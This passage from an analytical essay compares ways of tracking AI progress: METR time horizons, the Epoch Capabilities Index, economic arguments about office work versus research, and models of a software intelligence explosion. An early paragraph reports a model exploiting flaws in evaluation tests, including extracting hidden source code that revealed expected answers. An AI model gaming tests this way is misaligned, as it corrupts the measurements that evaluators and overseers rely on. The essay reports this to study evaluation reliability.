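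Once a model passes nearly every task, a handful of tasks can decide its score. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came mostly from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time on four problems, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model may simply be very good at optimisation. Whatever the reason, the time horizon, which people often treat as a measure of general ability, depended heavily on a few AI research tasks.

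Cheating caused even more trouble. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

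Longer tasks can extend the scale, but they are hard to time. Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate an existing program from its documentation without seeing the source code. The programs range from trivial utilities to huge software projects. Tom Adamczewski, one of the developers, says on an Epoch AI podcast that AI recreated a program of about 16,000 lines, which he thinks would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. He calls the estimate "extremely speculative" because nobody has timed a person doing it. MirrorCode also specifies exactly what the program must do, which is rare for several weeks' work in an office or laboratory.

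In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer horizon on programming tasks would not have revealed either weakness.

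### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. As Epoch AI describes it, a logistic curve links this number to the score that a model should get on each benchmark. The curve has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but an inferred difficulty takes the place of the human time.

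Epoch AI infers these difficulties from models that were run on several of the same tests. Suppose one model scores 80% on test A and 20% on test B. This suggests that B is harder. If a second model was run only on B and scored 50%, it is probably stronger than the first and would probably score above 80% on A. Chains of overlapping results let Epoch compare models released years apart, even after the older tests have saturated.

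ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, GPT-5's time horizon would be about 16 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

One number per model is enough only if scores on different benchmarks rise together. Suppose one model scores 70% on office tasks and 30% on research tasks, while another does the reverse. If both tests are equally difficult, the index would give both models the same value and predict 50% in all four cases, which is off by 20 percentage points each time. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

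### Why benchmark scores rise together

Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI ranked models on a range of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so how models rank in mathematics predicts how they rank in coding nearly as well as another coding test would.

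These correlations partly reflect progress over time. Almost any test ranks a 2025 model above one from 2019, so two tests can correlate strongly across years even if they might correlate only weakly among models released at the same time. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to treat the correlations with caution. Its categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the result doesn't directly show how office work relates to research.

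Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* comes closer to answering this. It uses principal component analysis, a method for finding the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum accounts for about half of the variance and gives positive weight to a wide variety of benchmarks, which fits the idea of a general capability. Its largest weights are on science questions, coding, mathematics and puzzles, so it reflects only the kinds of task that the available benchmarks test.

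The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. It reflects the main difference between models that remained after accounting for general capability, which was roughly between acting in office software and solving research-level mathematics. Models with high values on it do better than their general capability would suggest on The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and on OSWorld. They do worse on FrontierMath Tier 4 and some vision tests. Anthropic's models had the highest values and OpenAI's the lowest, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

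The difference may be getting smaller. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares separate software and mathematics indices with the general ECI. In most generations, Claude models have scored higher on the software index than on the general one, but the mathematics index for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was within one point of the general one.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, for example by buying training data for every field. Scores would still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers have enough money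 to build them.

The evidence for either case is weak. Epoch AI counts Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding and Claude did not become exceptional at maths as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that case, although the skills it teaches might still carry over to other fields. On the other side, Epoch AI notes that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also do almost as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. But the game and the programming languages all have clear rules, so these results are weak evidence about whether skills carry over to work that is hard to check.

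### Whether ordinary work and research have separated

In the deep case, the choice between the two kinds of benchmark would matter mainly for levels and timing, since AI might become useful in research a year or two before it does in bookkeeping, or the other way round. In the contingent case, the two kinds move together only while developers keep working on both. If a laboratory switched most of its effort to AI research, they could diverge, and no one could predict this from past correlations.

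Scores since mid-2025 offer a rough test. Percentages are hard to compare directly, because a rise from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as one from 50% to 67%. Both are a doubling of the odds of success, which is the quantity that METR's curve and the ECI both use. The table shows how quickly the odds doubled on four measures:

| Measure | Kind of work | Earlier score | Later score | Time for the odds to double |
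|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, win-or-tie rate | Ordinary work | 47.6%, September 2025 | 74%, February 2026 | About 3 months |
| Remote Labor Index | Ordinary work | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 | About 3 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| OpenAI's internal tasks of 2 to 4 hours | AI research | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

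All four measures rose quickly, as they would if they tracked general progress. The two office benchmarks rose faster than one research measure and slower than the other, so progress on research was not clearly faster or slower than on ordinary work.

The speeds aren't reliable enough for a closer comparison. Agents had larger budgets on the Remote Labor Index in 2026, and Epoch AI corrected many FrontierMath problems between the two dates. The speeds also depend on the slope in the ECI formula. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, a small improvement in a model can raise its score from almost zero to almost 100%.

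Comparing models released around the same time is a better test of whether the two kinds of task measure different things, because general progress over the years can't explain the differences between those models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out in August 2025. GPT-5 had the longer time horizon on METR's original suite, at 138 minutes against 114, but it won or tied on about 39% of GDPval tasks, compared with 47.6% for Opus 4.1. This is weak evidence, since the confidence intervals for the two horizons overlap almost completely and file formatting affected the GDPval scores. A few months later, Google announced Gemini 3 with a table showing it ahead on nineteen benchmarks, yet Gemini 3 Pro completed three Remote Labor Index projects, against six for the older agent Manus. That difference is small enough that it could be chance. Both cases still suggest that a buyer can't rely on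 general or research scores to choose a model for office work.

A general index may be enough to detect a broad change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An index like this can show that progress has sped up, but explaining why requires other evidence.

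Some of the largest differences are within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code to run finished models for users. One reason may be that developers can more easily train models on work that a program can check. Newsroom America cites choosing a research direction as an example of work that is hard to check. Many office tasks are also hard to check, though reconciling an account is not. Progress in programming may therefore match progress in bookkeeping more closely than it matches progress in choosing what to research.

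## The economic argument for tracking ordinary work

The heads of several AI companies expect AI to do much of its good through research. In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thinks AI's impact on scientific progress may "surpass everything else". They also point out that three of the five benefits Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Erdil and Barnett think this view lacks rigorous economic support, and use US growth statistics to argue against it.

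They think an AI that could do all research, and was used only for research, would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they claim the same AI would be worth more in other jobs.

### How they divide up US growth

US labour productivity (output per hour of work) has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. About half of this growth came from capital deepening, meaning more machines, buildings and software per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points or so came from total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that more labour or capital can't explain. Research raises output mainly by raising TFP, so Erdil and Barnett ask how much of the 0.8 points came from research.

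For privately funded research, they use an official estimate of about 0.2 points. Public research is only about a quarter of US research spending, but its benefits probably spread more widely. *The Returns to Government R&D* by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) attributes about a quarter of TFP growth to it, or another 0.2 points. That brings their total for research to about 0.4 points.

| Source of growth | Points per year | Share of labour productivity growth |
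|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Private and public research | about 0.4 | about 20% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | about 0.55 | about 30% |

"Everything else" includes better management, knowledge that spreads from one firm to another, and learning-by-doing, in which workers get better at a process by repeating it. In a version from December 2025, Fieldhouse and Mertens slightly lower their estimate for public research, to a fifth of TFP growth since the Second World War, which would reduce the total to 0.36 points and research's share to 19%.

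The second step of the argument compares elasticities, which measure how much output rises when an input rises by 1%. Adding 1% more labour across the economy would raise US output by about 0.6%. Erdil and Barnett think this is about five times the effect of 1% more research, which would therefore be about 0.12%. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create the most value by automating ordinary labour, because that is what the economy now pays most for. Companies also have a commercial reason to start there, since a firm captures only part of the benefit of its research. For both reasons, they expect AI laboratories to earn more from office agents than from research assistants, and they recommend that benchmarks prioritise office skills.

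### Why research's share is probably above 20%

The 0.2 points for private research exclude the gains to the firms that invest in it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the source of this kind of estimate, covers only the benefits to other firms. The bureau advises counting both to get the total effect. Its index of the investing firms' own gains, available in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, rose from 96.9 in 1988 to 101.5 in 2024, or about 0.13% a year. Erdil and Barnett presumably count these gains as capital deepening, because official statistics treat research as an asset that firms own. Counting them as research instead would raise research's contribution to 0.53 points, or 28% of labour productivity growth.

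This omission also weakens one of their supporting arguments. They note that capital deepening contributed about five times as much to growth as private research did, and that US firms also spend about five times as much on capital ($5 trillion a year against $1 trillion). They take this match as a sign that their estimate is about right. But the match could easily be a coincidence, because firms decide how much to spend on research by what they expect to gain themselves, and the 0.2 points measure only what other firms gain.

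A larger correction applies to capital, since firms buy more equipment partly because research has made it worth buying. When a logistics company buys warehouse robots, the purchase counts as capital deepening in the statistics, but the company couldn't have bought them if nobody had invented them.

Standard growth theory gives a simple way to credit this investment to its cause. Suppose research raises TFP by *a* points a year. Output per worker then rises by *a* directly, and firms respond by investing more, until capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker. If labour's share of income is 0.6 and capital's is 0.4, total growth *g* from this source is

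g = a + 0.4g, so g = a / 0.6

When *a* is 0.4 points, research accounts for 0.67 points of growth, about 35% of the 1.9 points. Including the direct gains to firms raises research's share to roughly 45%, which is more than double the original figure but still less than half.

These corrections change the historical account more than the comparison with labour. If AI added many more workers to the economy, firms would buy equipment for them too, so the effect of general labour would increase in the same proportion as that of research, and the fivefold difference between the two elasticities would remain.

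### Whether research causes most productivity growth

Critics of the 20% figure can argue that growth statistics miss much of what research does, because so many of its benefits, which economists call spillovers, go to people other than those who paid for the research. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) describes several kinds. Competitors copy a new product, customers get something worth more to them than its price, and later researchers build on the idea. For example, GPS depends on Einstein's general relativity, and ride-hailing companies depend on GPS. Some spillovers are harmful, as when two laboratories duplicate each other's work or a firm profits mainly by taking customers from its rivals.

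Instead of following each spillover, Jones and Summers compare the country's total research spending with the growth of the whole economy. In their simplest version, the benefit of a dollar spent on research is

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth that research causes each year, r is the discount rate that converts future benefits into today's money, and x / y is research spending as a share of GDP. If research causes all long-run growth of 1.8% a year, takes up 2.7% of GDP, and future benefits are discounted at 5%, each dollar returns $13.30. Jones and Summers then correct for delays, the cost of new equipment and growth that needs no research. Even their very conservative versions rarely go below $4.

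Erdil and Barnett would reject the assumption that research causes all growth. But with their figure of 0.4 points, the formula still gives a return of about $3 per dollar, or $1.80 if the benefits take ten years to arrive. Research can be an excellent investment even if it accounts for only a small part of growth, because the country spends so little on it.

Erdil and Barnett say that large spillovers are possible in principle, but they doubt that research explains most TFP growth, because TFP varies between places and periods for many other reasons. This is a reasonable argument against crediting research with all growth, but a weaker one against crediting it with most growth in the leading economies. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting foreign technology and running its firms better, but someone had to develop that technology first.

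Learning-by-doing raises a similar problem. Jones and Summers point out that it typically follows the introduction of a new product or process. For example, aircraft workers get faster at building a new model, but only after engineers have designed it. Other cases seem to involve no research. A Swedish ironworks at Horndal became more productive without any formal investment, which economists call the Horndal effect. Nobody has a good estimate of how much growth comes from learning-by-doing without research.

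In their best answer, Erdil and Barnett accept their opponents' assumption that research causes all TFP growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort has risen sharply while progress per researcher has fallen. Doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By Erdil and Barnett's reading, these estimates imply that even then, 1% more research spending raises output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour.

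*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) shows how economists derive such a number. Research effort grew by 4.2% a year, while the productivity that the paper attributes to ideas grew by 1.61% a year. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.38, so 1% more research eventually raises productivity by 0.38%. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that new ideas explain all of that productivity growth.

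Past shares may also be a poor guide to the future. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2023) argues that several sources of US growth since the 1950s, such as rising education, can't continue indefinitely. He argues that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the number of people searching for ideas worldwide. This could make research more important than its past share suggests, although "people searching for ideas" might include many who don't work in formal research.

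### Where more AI workers would add the most

In Erdil and Barnett's figures, general labour has five times the effect of research but costs 20 times as much. An extra dollar of research labour therefore adds about four times as much output as an extra dollar of general labour. With the higher elasticity of 0.3, it adds ten times as much. Automating general labour offers the larger total gain only if there is enough AI labour to do all of that work.

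As a rough calculation, suppose that AI workers are as productive as people, that they all go into either general labour or research, and that the elasticities stay constant. Research labour is now about 5% of all labour, so an AI workforce of that size would double research labour if it all went into research.

| Size of AI workforce, compared with all present labour | Gain in output if used as general labour | Gain if used in research, elasticity 0.12 | Gain if used in research, elasticity 0.3 |
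|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| Equal | 52% | 44% | about 150% |
| Ten times as large | about 320% | 89% | about 390% |

While AI workers are scarce, they add more output in research than in general labour under either elasticity estimate. With the lower estimate, general labour overtakes research once the AI workforce is about as large as the human one, but with the higher estimate, research stays ahead even in the last row of the table.

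The later rows deserve little trust. They assume that laboratories could use 20 or 200 times as many researchers without more equipment, although Erdil and Barnett stress that research needs laboratories and instruments too. The calculation also leaves out the years that a discovery may take to affect output. Even the first row is probably biased towards research, because it applies an estimate for all research spending to researchers alone.

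The table also measures gains to society, but an AI company cares about what customers will pay. A business will pay for an AI bookkeeper up to roughly what the bookkeeping is worth to it. It won't pay for the part of a discovery's value that goes to competitors and future researchers. Companies might therefore put most of their AI into ordinary work even if it would do more good in research. This makes Erdil and Barnett's argument more convincing as a forecast of where AI will earn money than as a claim about where it would create the most value.

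### Health and national power

Output statistics leave out some of the most important results of research. If a new drug lets a retired woman live five years longer, GDP includes the price of the drug but not the value of the extra years to her. Jones and Summers cite economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the annual gains from longer lives have exceeded the measured growth in consumption. About 30% of US research spending goes to health, so growth accounting omits much of what that spending is meant to achieve. Official statistics also tend to understate growth when products improve or new ones appear.

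Erdil and Barnett's title refers to "value", but their figures measure output. Amodei's list is about benefits to humanity, so someone could accept every number in the growth accounting and still think that research is the most important thing AI could do. Erdil and Barnett also predict that automating other work will be the main way AI speeds up medical progress, because researchers depend on infrastructure that other people build. This must be partly right, because a drug candidate helps nobody until someone has tested, manufactured and delivered it. But the growth figures don't show how much faster medicine would advance with more AI nurses and lab builders than with more AI biologists.

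Governments may also care more about power than about economic output. A lead in chip design, cyberattacks or weapons could matter more to a state than a larger rise in consumer spending, and competition with other states could push it to use scarce AI in those fields first. The same applies to AI research, even setting aside the possibility that it speeds up its own progress.

Military research may increase a country's power without doing much for its economic growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that additional money for non-defence research raised productivity over the following 8 to 15 years, with returns of 140% to 210%. They found little evidence that defence research led to a lasting increase in productivity within 15 years, possibly because secrecy limits its spread. Defence research would look like a poor use of money if judged by its effect on productivity, but governments fund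 it mainly for other reasons.

Erdil and Barnett could still be right about growth despite this objection, and growth and power are hard to separate. A country needs factories, transport and a large tax base to turn a weapon design into a working arsenal, and ordinary work supplies all of these. The objection also supports tracking only certain kinds of research. A defence ministry would learn more from tests of chip design and cyberattack than from an average over all research tasks, which might include a lot of biology and mathematics.

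### From economic value to a choice of benchmark

Even if ordinary work is worth far more than research, it might not be the better thing to measure. The size of an activity shows how much is at stake if AI can do it, but not whether a test of that activity will give early warning. Economists watch building permits to forecast recessions because permits come before construction, even though issuing them is a tiny part of the economy. AI's performance in research could be useful in the same way if progress there reliably came before progress elsewhere.

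Erdil and Barnett's argument about economic value supports using tests of ordinary work as an early warning only when combined with their separate prediction that AI will take over many common jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job. If that prediction is right, these tests would show large effects on jobs coming before research is fully automated. Even then, partial success at research tasks might be the better sign of how fast AI itself will improve.

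Wages are also an imperfect guide to which ordinary tasks to test. The figure of 0.6 covers all labour, including nursing, driving and building, while the benchmarks Erdil and Barnett have in mind test computer work. The 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, well under half of all US pay, and some of their work is physical too. The economic argument is a good reason to weight office tasks by wages, as GDPval did when choosing occupations, but a weaker reason to rank office benchmarks above research benchmarks, because much of the economic value it describes comes from work that neither kind tests.

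## The feedback argument for tracking AI research

In the economic comparison, AI research counts as a small part of all research, which is itself a small part of the economy. That could badly understate its importance, because AI that is good at AI research would help build its own successors. If those successors were also better researchers, progress could speed up without extra people or chips, and scores in bookkeeping, law and medicine might rise faster.

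The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, and thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a more careful version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do everything people now do to improve AI software, while the stock of chips stayed the same. Software here includes model design, training methods, data and harnesses. The time it takes to build factories wouldn't delay this kind of progress.

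Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to be numerous because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025, they estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. But the copies might work slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds to do one second of an expert's thinking, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

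### When progress would speed up

Eth and Davidson give an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers take two months and double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

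Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take two months, one and a half months, and just over one month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, so the growing workforce completes each one in less time.

The same condition can be written for any rate of growth. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let R be research effort. A standard model of research gives

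growth rate of A = c × A^(−b) × R^k

where c is a constant, b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to

A^(−b) × A^k = A^(k − b)

Growth accelerates if k/b is above 1 and slows down if k/b is below 1.

Researchers can estimate k/b before AI takes over the work. If software has improved at a steady rate, growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so k/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates that Epoch AI had made for several kinds of software:

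| Field | Estimate of k/b |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to today's AI, but its estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate also uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and measures the computing power needed to train a system instead of to run it. Their best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, because the estimates leave out some improvements made after training and many new capabilities. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

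*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio at about 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It also cites estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. With the same growth in effort, these would give ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1, so the historical record doesn't settle whether the feedback loop would accelerate or fade.

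These values imply very different rates of progress. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With a ratio of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and continue to shorten until software approaches some physical limit. Even the slower case would improve software roughly 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think this might be similar to the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

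### Whether experiments would hold it back

In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett accept that if research needed only researchers, a runaway loop would be about as likely as not. But they object that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A million automated researchers might produce excellent proposals and then have to wait for the same chips. Erdil and Barnett note that the compute used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter but doesn't show how much.

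The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of thought can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, no matter how much there is of the other.

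Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use 0.7 as an illustration, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Give thought and compute equal weight, and set the present amount of each to 1. The standard formula is then

research output = (½ × thought^(−3/7) + ½ × compute^(−3/7))^(−7/3)

If compute stays at 1, more thought has the following effect:

| Thought, compared with today | Research output, compared with today |
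|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited | 5.0 times |

With unlimited thought, the first term in the brackets disappears and output is 2^(7/3), or about 5. Researchers could at first make a year's progress in about ten weeks, but this would be a one-time increase. Ideas would continue to get harder to find, so growth would slow again unless someone supplied more chips.

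The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 it would be twofold, and at 0.9 it would be 512-fold, which would barely constrain the loop. An elasticity estimated from factories therefore can't show that the loop in AI research would stall early. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that their evidence is low-quality and say they can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. They treat a runaway loop as unlikely mainly because inputs in other parts of the economy are often hard to substitute.

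Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better harnesses.

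Reducing the compute an experiment takes helps only if the experiments that researchers need don't grow at the same time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers the possibility that new ideas have to be tested on models close to the newest ones. The number of such tests a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. Better software makes both amounts go further by the same factor, so the number of tests stays the same. Being able to experiment with GPT-3 on a laptop would then be of little use, because researchers are trying to improve newer models.

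Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so a strong shift from staff to compute would suggest that the two are easy to substitute for each other. A simple model gave an elasticity of 2.58. When they allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

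A runaway loop is plausible under the estimate above 1 but nearly ruled out under the one below 1. With an elasticity above 1, the condition for runaway growth is still that k exceeds b. With one below 1, growth can run away only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and thought and compute have equal weight, k has to be more than twice b.

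The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong.

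Training the largest models also takes months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay a runaway loop but not prevent it, because developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If software became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective compute. They might also find improvements that don't require a new model.

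### Loops that include chips and the wider economy

AI could also help relieve a shortage of compute by designing better chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The probability is 65% for a loop through better chip technology and 80% for one through the production of more chips. These are judgements, but the one on chip technology has some historical support. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate that, between 2006 and 2022, each doubling of cumulative research spending on graphics processors halved the cost of computing about five times. They warn that this estimate may be somewhat too high.

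The feedback loops through hardware are probably slower, because a new chip design has to be manufactured before it can run any AI. They also partly support Erdil and Barnett's claim that AI could speed up chip supply only if firms used it throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably in the industries that supply it. Much of the work in those industries is ordinary work. If the fastest growth requires AI that can help build factories, run purchasing departments and maintain power stations, a forecaster who watches only AI research will miss part of the feedback loop.

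In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that help one another, together with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This shows how a little automation elsewhere can support a loop that might otherwise stall, though it isn't a forecast, because nothing real grows without limit. They also find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

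A weaker economic feedback loop already operates inside AI companies. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can speed up AI progress even if AI has little effect on the economy as a whole. Sales of office agents can therefore contribute to faster AI research.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

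G = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

Progress sustains its own acceleration if G is above 1. They put the first quantity, the ratio k/b, at 1. They get the third from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when the logarithm of training compute rises by one unit. They assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute. G is therefore above 1 if one extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for G to exceed 1, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

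Comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower, gives an estimate of how much each point has raised productivity. Studies from that time don't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% needed. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain.

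Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one input to research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be about 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

The average could still hide a recent increase. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research is 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, the threshold falls to about 8%, below the 9% estimate.

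Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore reasonable but fragile. The fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, and that supports the conclusion better than the gap between 9% and 15% does.

A loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it for long. AI may improve only some parts of the process, particularly those where a program can check the result. Once AI has made one stage of a training run need almost no resources, further work on that stage saves little, because the other stages still need as much as before. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short accelerations "growth spurts".

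### Whether the gains would reach other work

Even if the feedback loop does run away, AI might become extremely good at improving AI software and still be mediocre at selling insurance. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a system can't get good at most kinds of work without practising them, and that AI companies don't have the data for this. The internet contains a lot of advice about running a company, but few complete records of the decisions and their results. Reed compares learning from such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is itself the finished work.

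More efficient learning wouldn't help if there is nothing to learn from. Simulation might, but Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell whether a simulation was any good without trying the results on real customers or voters. He cites a finding that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He thinks AI that improved itself inside a data centre would mostly learn to do well on tests.

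Automated researchers might instead invent a way for AI to learn on the job as quickly as a capable person. AI would then need only a short period of practice in each occupation. Reed answers that the researchers couldn't judge which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test the methods on. Cunningham and colleagues think AI working on narrow targets might discover such a method, but there is little evidence either way.

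Reed's objection is most convincing for work whose success depends on how other people react, such as sales, management or politics. It is weaker for reconciling accounts, where fixed rules can catch many mistakes. It also applies mainly to AI developed in isolation, whereas the leading companies can learn from how their many customers use AI if those customers agree to share the data. In practice, Reed's argument may mean that the loop raises scores in ordinary work after a delay that varies by occupation.

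In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI research could speed up greatly while office work improved at its old pace, because the condition for acceleration includes only the narrow abilities that improve AI software, not the broad ones that matter to the economy. Benchmarks could detect such a split if they covered both kinds of task. Scores on the two have risen at broadly similar speeds since mid-2025, so there is no clear sign of a split yet.

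### What the strength of the loop means for measurement

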